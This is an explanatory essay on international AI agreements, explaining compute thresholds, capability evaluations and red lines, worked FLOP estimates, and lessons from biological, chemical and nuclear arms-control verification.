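# Compute thresholds, evaluations and red lines in international AI agreements: what they are for, and what happens without them

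## What an international AI agreement is, and the three elements at issue

An international AI agreement is a text in which governments, AI companies or both set out how they will develop, test or restrict advanced AI. The current series began in November 2023, when governments met for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England and issued the Bletchley Declaration. Further summits followed in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and India in 2026, and governments and companies have signed more texts both at and between summits.

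Critics complain that most of these documents lack a compute threshold to define which models are covered, evaluations to find out what those models can do, and red lines to set out what nobody may do.

### Frontier models and training compute

The models in question are general-purpose, meaning that the same model can write an essay, fix computer code and answer a chemistry question. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability of its time, so an unchanged model can stop being a frontier model when newer models become much more capable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that the British government first defined frontier AI by comparison with "today's most advanced models" and later dropped the word "today's", so that the frontier moves as models improve.

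An AI model gets its abilities from training rather than from rules that developers write by hand. The model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training sets them. The developer feeds in examples, and an algorithm measures how far the model's output is from what it should have been, then adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. This happens over billions or trillions of examples. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that grew out of the Bletchley summit, says that pre-training, the first and most compute-intensive stage, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

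All of that adjusting is arithmetic, so it can be counted. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with chip speed, which manufacturers quote in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled; chip speed is then the reading on the speedometer.

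Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a worked example. An NVIDIA A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one chip running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. For a whole training run the sum is

number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of running time.

A developer would need about 53,000 A100 chips running at full speed for a week to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount above which regulators in the European Union presume that a model poses systemic risk. In practice it would take longer, because no developer keeps so many chips at full speed. Another study titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, written by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the European Commission's research centre, describes a second method that starts from the number of parameters instead of the hardware. If the two methods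 give very different results for the same model, somebody has made a mistake or a false declaration.

This number is attractive to people drafting an agreement for two reasons. A developer can estimate it before training starts, because developers have to plan for the chips they will need, whereas a test of what a model can do has to wait until the model exists. An outsider can also check the number. For example, a company that rents out computing power could confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model.

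### Declarations, company commitments and treaties

A declaration is a signed statement of principles or intentions that creates no legal duty. Governments can issue one by themselves. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. The call does not legally oblige anyone to carry out the testing.

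Companies can also sign voluntary commitments, in which developers make promises about their own conduct. The best-known set dates from the 2024 Seoul summit, where 16 companies undertook to set thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* raises the possibility that an American court could read a general safety commitment as the source of a duty of care, or treat a false claim about it as misleading advertising, though that legal force would come from domestic law. Governments and companies sign some texts together. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands published and the press also calls the Paris Call, carries the names of nine governments and nine companies.

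A treaty is an agreement between states that is binding in international law. An AI company would not be a party to one, so a state that joins has to make its companies comply through its own legislation.

### Binding is one thing, definite is another

It is tempting to rank these documents from weak to strong, with treaties on top, and to leave it there. That ranking covers only one property. In *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), Abbott, Keohane and colleagues separate the question of whether a rule legally binds those who accept it, which they call obligation, from the question of whether it unambiguously defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids, which they call precision. (They add delegation, the handing of authority to a third party to interpret and apply the rule.) Each can vary independently of the others, and their examples fill all four corners of the resulting square:

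| | General terms | Definite terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, 1985 | Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, 1987 |
| **Not binding** | Group of Seven | Helsinki Final Act on European security, 1975 |

The states that joined the Vienna Convention took on treaty obligations, but most of the substance was in general, even exhortatory language. The states at Helsinki agreed to a fairly precise text that was explicitly not binding. Abbott and his co-authors add that a declaration could have exactly the same content as a treaty.

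Whether an AI commitment is legally binding is a separate question from whether it is definite enough to check. A treaty article under which "each party shall ensure that advanced AI is safe" would be binding, but no official could establish whether a state had broken it. If a company promised on its website to send every model it trains with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to outside testers thirty days before release, the promise would not be legally binding, but a journalist with the dates and the compute figure could tell whether the company had kept it. The complaint about missing thresholds, evaluations and red lines is mostly about how definite the texts are, so turning a vague declaration into a treaty would not answer it unless the wording also became more definite.

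### Thresholds, evaluations and red lines

A **compute threshold** is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. Exceeding it shows only that the model is large, which is some reason to suspect that it is capable. Koessler and colleagues call training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk and would use the threshold only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

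A **dangerous-capability evaluation** tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. One common design is the uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it with, say, only an internet connection. The difference between the groups' results shows how much the model helped. An evaluation's findings have no consequences until someone has decided which results would be unacceptable.

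A **capability threshold** is a stated level of ability that triggers a duty once a model reaches it. Usually, the developer must add protections before continuing. Koessler and colleagues distinguish it from a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. Under American aviation guidance, for example, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should not occur more than once in a billion flight hours. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled, but think estimates of AI risk are not yet reliable enough to depend on heavily.

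A **red line** is a use, behaviour, capability or development practice that an agreement forbids outright. People use this term more loosely than the others, applying it to anything from a ban on a particular weapon to a general expression of alarm. Bengio and colleagues' glossary has entries for FLOP, evaluations and risk thresholds, but none for red lines.

A red line and a capability threshold can use the same measurement, but they differ in what a developer must do on reaching it. A test score is a capability threshold if developers who reach it must add safeguards, and a red line if they must stop. A red line can also be set in compute. Some proposals in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* include a second, much higher FLOP threshold above which nobody would be allowed to train a model, with narrow exceptions.

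### One model's path through an agreement

Suppose that a group of states has concluded a treaty on frontier AI, and that a company in one of them is planning a model called Larch. (The treaty, the model and the numbers are all imaginary.)

The treaty sets a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The company intends to run 50,000 chips for 70 days, with each chip sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second. That comes to about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the threshold, so the company must notify its government before the run begins and give the finished model to outside evaluators before release. These requirements apply even though nobody has yet suggested that Larch is dangerous.

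The evaluators recruit 200 people with no laboratory training and set them a harmless planning task that stands in for one step in making a biological weapon. Half of them can use only the internet, and 10 of those 100 succeed. The other 100 can also use Larch, and 40 succeed. Larch has quadrupled the success rate, and the treaty's capability threshold is a doubling, so the company must now build in safeguards and submit the model again. When it does, 30 out of 100 succeed.

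The red line now applies. It bars anyone covered by the treaty from releasing a model that, even with its safeguards switched on, doubles the success rate of untrained people at this task. Twice the baseline is 20, and Larch is at 30, so it cannot be released. The states agreed beforehand that the company's government must then refuse permission, inform the other parties within ten days and send inspectors to confirm that the weights are in secure storage. They also agreed that if the company releases Larch anyway, the other parties will cut off its supply of chips.

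Bengio and colleagues use the term "if-then commitments" for arrangements of this kind, in which the parties first name the conditions and then the actions that each condition will trigger. Agreeing on these in advance matters because a company with a finished model, a launch date and a competitor close behind is badly placed to decide for the first time how much danger is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds may prevent motivated reasoning about acceptable risk, and the same argument applies to red lines.

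### What breaks when one element is missing

Without a compute threshold, the duty to test falls on whoever develops "advanced" or "frontier" models. The company behind Larch can then argue, perhaps sincerely, that its model is not at the frontier because a rival released a better one last month. The code of conduct that the Group of Seven agreed in 2023, for example, is for "organizations developing the most advanced AI systems", and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* names it as a document that a compute threshold could clarify. Testing every model instead would be a large undertaking, since by that article's count more than 200 models already exceed 10²³ FLOP, up from two in 2017.

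However, the treaty loses a filter here, and measures other than compute might also serve as one. Heim and Koessler consider several, including the number of users and direct measures of capability, and find them harder to apply early on. For example, a developer knows how many people use a model only after releasing it.

Without evaluations, the parties know that Larch is large but not what it can do. They could forbid it for its size, which would also stop harmless large models, or they could take the company's word about what it can do. Models below a compute threshold can also be dangerous. When researchers set MegaSyn, a specialised drug-discovery tool, to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents. A compute threshold for frontier models would probably not cover such a tool. If a red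 line on helping with weapons has no test attached, the parties might discover that a company had crossed it only after somebody had used the weapon.

The loss of the red line is less visible because the treaty still appears to work. The company notifies its government, the evaluators run their study, and the figure of 40 in 100 goes into a report. If the treaty still has a capability threshold, the company must also add safeguards, which helps somewhat. But if the safeguards fall short, nothing in the treaty stops the release. The company decides for itself, much as each Seoul signatory sets its own thresholds, and a cautious company has no assurance that a less cautious one will stop at the same point.

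The usual list of three elements leaves out a fourth, the stated consequence for crossing a red line. If the states behind the Larch treaty had agreed on the red line but not on what to do about a breach, they would have to negotiate a response with the model already out, and some of them would have companies of their own to protect.

This case for including every element may be too simple, because a real treaty also has to attract signatories. Abbott and colleagues do not treat more binding or more precise rules as inherently better, and they note that softer arrangements may suit parties whose interests diverge. They also point out that the Vienna Convention, which set general terms, came only two years before the Montreal Protocol, which set exact ones. A vague AI declaration might therefore be a failure, or it might be an early stage of something firmer. The dispute is over whether an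 agreement needs a compute threshold, evaluations and red lines to restrain anyone, and over what developers and governments do in the meantime if it has none of them.

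## The case for definite terms, tested on earlier arms and environmental treaties

Arms negotiators argued about definite terms long before anybody trained a frontier model, and critics of the AI declarations have largely taken over their reasoning. It has four steps:

1. Each rival gains by breaking an agreement that the others keep.
2. A rival will therefore keep the agreement only if the others would notice a breach and recognise it as one.
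3. The others can recognise a breach only if the parties fixed the terms in advance.
4. For AI, fixing the terms means agreeing on a rule of scope, a measurement and a limit.

Parties gain from cheating only when an agreement stops them from doing something they want to do, and many agreements don't. Abbott and colleagues mention coordination standards, which parties have reason to follow as long as they expect everyone else to. A common format for reporting AI accidents would probably work this way. A promise to hold back a finished model would not, because a company that keeps the promise loses customers to one that breaks it. A government in the same position may fear much greater losses.

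Scholars disagree about whether states comply with treaties because they fear getting caught. Some emphasize enforcement. Others hold that governments mostly intend to keep their treaties and that many breaches come from unclear wording or a lack of means to comply, a view the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes made prominent in the 1990s. The case for definite terms holds on either view, because unclear wording gives cover to governments that cheat and lets well-meaning ones break an agreement by accident.

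The claim that the terms must come first needs more revision. Abbott and colleagues' three properties of a rule (obligation, precision and delegation) can partly substitute for one another, and domestic law can tolerate a lot of vagueness because it relies so heavily on delegation. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour settles in advance which driving is unacceptable, while a ban on reckless driving leaves a court to decide afterwards on the facts of the case. The Sherman Act, the American competition law of 1890, forbids conspiracies in restraint of trade and leaves judges to decide what those are. Few such judges exist for disputes between states. Governments usually interpret the vague rules that bind them, and no legislature can overturn a self-serving reading. So the parties need either terms fixed in advance or a referee they all accept, and no referee with worldwide authority over AI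 exists.

Abbott and colleagues observe that many treaty provisions are so general that nobody can meaningfully assess compliance with them. One is the article of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that calls on parties to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament. Governments usually choose such wording deliberately, because it suits them. Exact wording also has a weakness, since an exact limit permits everything below it. A footnote in Abbott and colleagues' paper gives the example of drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour and take "slowly" to mean ten less than usual. A sign reading "drive slowly" would bring them down to 40, while a limit of 55 would let them continue at 50.

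In an AI agreement, a compute threshold would supply the rule of scope, evaluations the measurement, and red lines the limit.

### What vague wording does to deterrence

The following sum is illustrative, and its numbers come from no real case. Suppose that a state would gain 10 units by secretly breaking an agreement and would lose 30 if the other parties held it to account, say by cutting off trade. Before it loses anything, somebody has to detect what it did, which happens with probability 0.8. The other parties then have to agree that it was a breach. Under exact terms they agree with probability 0.9. Under vague terms the accused state can offer an innocent reading, which some of the others will believe and some will find it convenient to believe, so the probability is only 0.3. The expected cost of cheating is

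- under exact terms, 0.8 × 0.9 × 30 = 21.6;
- under vague terms, 0.8 × 0.3 × 30 = 7.2.

Cheating brings in 10, so only the exact terms deter it.

Better surveillance would not make the vague agreement deter cheating here. Even with certain detection, the expected penalty would be 0.3 × 30 = 9, still less than the gain. Under exact terms, the chance of detection could fall to about 0.37 before cheating became worthwhile. The parties could also keep the vague wording and raise the penalty to about 42, but governments that hesitate to impose a small penalty in an ambiguous case are unlikely to impose a large one.

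The cost of 30 is the least certain number in the calculation. It depends on the other parties' willingness to act once they have agreed that a breach took place, which the wording of a treaty cannot guarantee.

Real agreements on weapons have combined scope, measurement and limit in different ways:

| Agreement | Scope | Measurement | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, signed 1972 | All biological agents and toxins | None | No weapons |
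| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed 1974 | American and Soviet underground weapon tests | Seismic readings | 150 kilotons |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, in force 1997 | All toxic chemicals, with lists and quantities for inspection | Declarations and on-site inspection | No weapons |
| International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards | Nuclear material under inspection | Accounting and inspection | No diversion to weapons |

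### Biological weapons

The United States announced the end of its biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969, and Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. The British draft banned research and provided for on-site verification, but American and Soviet negotiators deleted both provisions, according to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. States signed the resulting convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. Under its terms, as NTI, an American nonproliferation organisation, summarises them, the parties promised to resolve problems through consultation and to cooperate with any investigation opened by the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

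A few months before the signing, the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes the decision to several pressures, including one from Soviet biologists who saw military backing as a way to bring genetic engineering into a field that had fallen behind. According to Leitenberg, the programme grew to 40 to 50 facilities, including seven or eight plants that were ready to begin producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order.

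Western governments got an inside account of the programme only when the director of one of its main laboratories defected in October 1989, more than fourteen years after the convention came into force. Britain and the United States protested jointly the following spring. When an officer from the programme brought its written denial to the Soviet foreign ministry, the deputy minister, Victor Karpov, told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true," according to a presentation by CISSM (2013), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland. American and British leaders and officials raised the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, and Mikhail Gorbachev kept denying that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992 and agreed to let outsiders into the military laboratories, but talks on how to do so petered out in 1996.

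This history supports the point about noticing a breach better than the point about wording. A programme of that size broke the convention on any reading, and the Soviet leadership had approved it before the signing, so loose terms were not the reason for it. The lack of inspectors made the programme easier to continue. It also left an honest party with no good way to show its compliance. Until mid-1971 American agencies were feeding Moscow a false story that the United States still had a covert programme. Leitenberg concludes from interviews with former officials that the story made no difference to Soviet decisions, but there were no inspectors who could have refuted it.

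The convention's wording mattered more afterwards, because it prohibits agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification but gives no figure for the quantities, so a government can call a suspicious laboratory defensive. Zilinskas reports that senior Russian officials have called the Soviet programme defensive since Vladimir Putin became president, despite Yeltsin's admission. On 7 December 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the convention's members that it still provides no way to verify compliance, as The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

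### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for inspections and sets many numerical thresholds. It sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, for inspection. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, explains the schedules in *Controlled Chemicals*. Schedule 1 chemicals can easily be used as weapons and have few peaceful uses, and no state may possess more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 chemicals have a moderate number of commercial uses. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is an ingredient in water-based inks and a starting material for mustard gas. Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, have been used as weapons or can help to make them, but industry uses them in large quantities.

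The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires a state to declare any plant site that makes, processes or consumes more than 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne of a Schedule 2 chemical in a year, depending on the chemical. Inspectors can visit sites that exceed ten times those amounts. They choose unpredictable dates, give at least 48 hours' notice, take samples, and check the records for signs of missing material.

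These quantities serve the same purpose as a compute threshold would in an AI agreement. An ink manufacturer that uses 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year has done nothing wrong, but it uses enough that it can be inspected. The prohibition is separate and much broader, covering any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not it is on a schedule. The schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to the treaty text published by the Parliament of Canada. A new nerve agent developed as a weapon is therefore already banned, although it may escape routine inspection until the parties add it to a schedule.

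The OPCW has verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of declared weapons since 1997, and 193 states belong to the convention. But the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* notes that Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside, and that the OPCW and many governments have accused Russia and Syria of keeping secret stocks and using them. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any site in that state, declared or not, at 12 hours' notice. No member had done so as of 2016, according to *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a UK government guide for British firms. As with the biological convention, members have been reluctant to act on their suspicions.

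Part of the difference between the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention comes from the weapons themselves, not from verification. Chemical weapons were always going to be easier to inspect, because a chemical arsenal runs to thousands of tonnes, whereas a starter culture of anthrax fits in a freezer.

### The 150-kiloton limit

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. It capped underground nuclear weapons tests at 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Despite this exact limit, the two governments spent most of the 1980s disputing whether the Soviet Union had exceeded it. *The Politics of Verification* is the fullest account, by van der Vink and Paine (1993), who plainly sympathise with a complete ban on testing.

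The figure came from bargaining inside the American government. The head of the arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150 after hearing overnight that the defense secretary would accept nothing lower. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored compliance with any of the three limits, so the choice had little to do with verification.

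To estimate a yield from abroad, seismologists measure the shock waves and convert their magnitude with an equation of the form

magnitude = a + b × log(yield) + site correction.

They take a and b from past explosions whose yields they know. The Americans mainly used tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep under the site weakens the waves. The rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits them better, so an explosion of the same size looks bigger there. American officials had known of this kind of error since 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

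In 1977 a US Air Force scientific panel conceded that readings of Soviet tests needed a downward correction, but it recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, to avoid underestimating any test. Readings above the 150-kiloton limit kept appearing, and from 1981 to 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* gives the accusers' side, claiming that the Carter administration adopted the correction to avoid challenging the Soviet Union, and that this brought tests that had looked like 300 kilotons within the limit. Later evidence favours the seismologists. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) attributed the charges of cheating to a failure to allow for geology. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. Van der Vink and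 Paine could compare only four of them with readings from a station in Norway, but all four agreed to within about 30 percent.

Officials also misread the statistics. American readings had an error of "a factor of two", meaning that 95 percent of readings of a true 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 might have been 300, as though a cheat could rely on the error. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of reading 150 or lower, and the same chance of reading above 600. Combining two independent kinds of seismic wave would have cut the factor from 2 to about 1.6, and combining three would have cut it to 1.5. The government never formally adopted the combined method, and policymakers kept hearing that the error was "a factor of two".

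To address the geological problem, the treaty required each side to give the other the yields of two tests from every distinct testing area, so that the other could calibrate its formula. The exchange was due on ratification, but some senators were withholding consent because they did not trust the readings. The exchange took place in June 1988, twelve years after the limit took effect. That year the two governments also measured explosions at each other's sites. For an American test in Nevada, the on-site method that the Reagan administration preferred to seismology gave 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. Distant Soviet seismometers gave 140, the yield the Americans had planned. The State Department declared the test compliant. The Senate consented to the treaty in September 1990, and ratification followed on 11 December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits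 ratification to the success of these joint experiments.

An exact limit is therefore of little use without an agreed way to interpret the instrument's readings. The worked example assumed that a compliant state is never accused of cheating. Suppose bad measurements lead the other parties to blame a compliant state half the time. Its expected loss from complying is then 0.5 × 30 = 15. The expected loss from cheating is still 21.6, which is 6.6 more, but cheating also gains the state 10, so it does better by cheating.

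Even so, the 150-kiloton limit seems to have held. The two countries set off about 500 underground explosions between the date it took effect and the treaty's ratification, and van der Vink and Paine find no Soviet reading outside the scatter expected from compliant tests. By Western estimates, the Soviet Union had tested underground at up to 3,000 kilotons before the treaty, whereas the dispute under the limit was over a factor of two.

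### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material to check that states are not diverting it to weapons, so it must decide how much missing material would be serious. It uses a unit called the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of a bomb cannot be ruled out. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) lists the current values, including 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms for highly enriched uranium.

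Many specialists think the plutonium figure is too high. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* includes estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that range from 1 kilogram, for a skilled builder who wants only a one-kiloton explosion, to 6 kilograms, for an unskilled one who wants 20 kilotons. The IAEA has nevertheless kept its figure. Moore explains that inspectors have to visit often enough that nobody could divert a significant quantity between visits, so halving the figure would roughly double the number of inspections at an agency that is chronically short of money. Any change also means a political fight among the members.

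This is the historical number that most resembles a compute threshold. It is a proxy for a danger that also depends on the builder's skill, and people use it to plan inspections and budgets. Even a doubtful number can be useful for this, because everyone knows what it is and can organise their work around it. The drawback is that a state with good engineers might build a weapon from a smaller amount, which the inspections do not aim to catch.

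### Whether the numbers can come later

Diplomats have a good reason for starting with principles. The Vienna Convention set out general duties on ozone, and the Montreal Protocol added exact rules within two years, so no government had to accept a figure before it was ready. Abbott and colleagues add that the ozone regime later gained a non-compliance procedure, which appears to have affected behaviour. They describe a similar path in human rights, from the openly aspirational Universal Declaration of 1948 to the binding covenant on civil and political rights of 1966. In their view, even a non-binding declaration can gradually change what states expect of one another.

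That path is fairly common, but many agreements never follow it. Abbott and colleagues cite the whaling regime, whose rules changed in content but stayed about as firm as before, and the move from fixed to floating exchange rates, which replaced firm rules with looser ones. The Biological Weapons Convention has gone more than fifty years without an equivalent of the Montreal Protocol. In human rights, the move from the Universal Declaration to binding covenants took eighteen years. The Vienna Convention had the advantage of providing for later protocols, where negotiators could set numerical limits once they agreed on them.

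A vague AI declaration is therefore a more plausible first step if its signatories also name a forum and a date for settling the exact terms. By the end of 2026, more time had passed since the Bletchley Declaration than between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, and no worldwide AI agreement with exact limits had followed.

### Whether exact terms keep important states out

An AI treaty without the United States or China would mostly restrain the wrong parties, so one can reasonably object that a vague treaty both countries sign is better than a precise one neither signs. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, show that softer agreements have real advantages and that states often prefer them. A government that expects its military future to depend on AI has an obvious motive to avoid a numerical limit that might bind it at a bad moment.

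The test-ban negotiations suggest that a looser number can also win over a reluctant government. The Pentagon objected to a limit of 100 kilotons but accepted 150, without insisting on a vague term such as "moderate yields". The drafters also allowed for one or two slight accidental breaches a year, in what was informally called the "whoops" clause. Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Measures like these make signing less risky while keeping the limit clear.

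Some governments want precise terms to protect their sovereignty. When states met in Rome in 1998 to set up the International Criminal Court, the United States pressed for exact definitions of every crime so that the court would have less room for interpretation. Verification can attract signatories too. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can tell if others are complying, since few will accept limits on trust alone.

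The objector can fairly point out that this has a drawback. The 150-kiloton limit was acceptable largely because it interfered so little with the American weapons programme. Negotiators who set a lenient limit to win participation may end up with an agreement that is precise and well observed but has almost no effect.

### Frozen numbers and favoured incumbents

Exact terms also go out of date. The significant quantities date from 1980. The parties to the chemical convention first amended its schedules in 2019, twenty-two years after it came into force, when they added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). That is longer than the whole history of deep learning, and a compute threshold may go out of date within a few years.

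The chemical convention relied on a general ban that stayed current as its lists aged. The founding treaty of the European Economic Community took a similar approach to competition law. It named specific offences, such as price fixing, and added a general prohibition for whatever the drafters had not foreseen, with a court to interpret it. An AI agreement could use the same structure, but without a court it would need a quick procedure for updating its numerical thresholds. The IAEA's experience suggests that members will resist updates that cost them money.

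Good evidence supports the complaint that definite terms favour incumbents. Both superpowers were free to test above the 150-kiloton limit until it took effect in 1976, and before then American weapons designers set off explosions two to seven times the limit. A director of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory later testified that these tests had yielded enough data to certify the warheads for the next generation of missiles. A compute threshold with a distant starting date would similarly encourage AI companies to train models above it before it took effect. Those companies would keep their models, while newcomers would have to ask permission to train similar ones.

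Vague terms are no better for latecomers, though, because when each party interprets the rules for itself, powerful parties can get away with interpreting them more generously in their own favor. Who bears the burden depends on where the parties set the limit and whether it applies to what they already have. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the states with the largest stockpiles gave up the most. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and the United States nearly 30,000, and both had to destroy them all.

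### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Kilotons directly measure what the test-ban negotiators wanted to limit. Training compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, and an evaluation depends on the skill of the people who run it, so an AI agreement starts with a worse measure than kilotons, which still caused a decade of argument. A training run is also harder to detect, because it takes place inside a building, while a 150-kiloton underground explosion registers on seismometers all over the world. The 0.8 chance of detection in the worked example may be too high for AI, although data centres and chips leave traces that inspectors could follow.

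Watching a model being deleted also gives inspectors less assurance than watching nerve agent burn, because anyone with access to the model's weights can copy them beforehand. The private ownership of AI is a smaller difference, because chemical weapons inspectors have visited privately owned factories since the 1990s.

Speed may be the hardest problem. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the joint nuclear measurements of 1988 as a precedent for rivals working together on AI safety. This is encouraging, but the measurements came fourteen years after the treaty was signed. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that developers might need at least a year to get around certain technical limits on training, but warns that the estimate would not hold if AI systems were themselves inventing new algorithms quickly.

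Finally, the older treaties could tolerate some cheating. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted the factor-of-two error because they judged that one oversized test would bring the Soviet Union little military benefit and that a long series would show up in the readings. An AI agreement may not have that margin. If a single hidden training run could give its owner a decisive lead, the gain from cheating would be far more than 10. If the gain were 25, even the exact terms in the worked example would fail to deter cheating, because the cheater's expected loss would be only 21.6.

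## How a compute threshold works

Seismologists had to infer the size of a nuclear test from shock waves after the event. A company can work out a model's training compute in advance, from two numbers that it chooses itself. One is how many parameters the model will have. The other is how many tokens it will train on, a token being a short word or a piece of a longer one. The standard estimate is

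training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

For each token, the model first runs forward to make a prediction. This takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training algorithm then works backward through the model to find out how much each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more. Total training compute is therefore about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula to companies that need to know whether the EU's AI Act applies to them.

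Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the 10²⁶ that California and New York have chosen, so the model's developer has heavy duties under EU law but none under the two state laws.

Training compute depends on both the size of a model and the amount of text it is trained on, so a smaller model can take more compute than a larger one. In one of the European Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters takes 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. In another, a model with less than a sixth as many parameters takes 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because its developer used eleven times as much text.

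For "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula estimates the arithmetic better if it counts only the active parameters. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP with only the active parameters, which is below the EU's threshold, but twenty times as much with all of them, 9 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

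### Chips, days and dollars

The other way to estimate a training run's compute is to multiply the number of chips by the training time and by the speed at which the chips actually run, which is below their top speed. NVIDIA's H100, a common training chip, has a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 10,000 H100s together perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. They would take about 105 days to train the 400-billion-parameter model and would pass 10²⁵ FLOP around day 29.

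That is 25 million chip-hours. Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024 that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they called rather optimistic. At that price the run costs about $45 million, before salaries and failed experiments. A developer who wanted to be less conspicuous could use 1,000 chips, but the run would last nearly three years, and by the end competitors would probably have released something better for less. So the developer needs thousands of chips in one place for months. A run that large is hard to keep secret because somebody has to sell or rent out the chips and somebody has to supply the electricity.

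### Why regulators start with compute

The two fullest defences of compute thresholds are Heim and Koessler's paper and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. They agree closely, but they are not fully independent, because Lennart Heim co-wrote both.

The argument for compute thresholds depends on scaling laws, which are regularities researchers have measured across many training runs. As developers use more compute, a model's average prediction error, called its loss, falls fairly predictably. Models with lower loss tend to be better at practical tasks. More capable models also tend to be more dangerous, because criminals can do more with them and more people come to rely on them.

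Every relationship in that chain is loose. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones at some tasks, and an ability can appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. The danger also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well prepared society is. If compute correlated with loss, loss with ability, and ability with risk at 0.8 each, with no other connection between them, compute and risk would correlate at only about 0.5. These numbers are made up, and nobody has measured the correlation between ability and risk. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, and they cite Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who doubts that it is good enough to regulate by.

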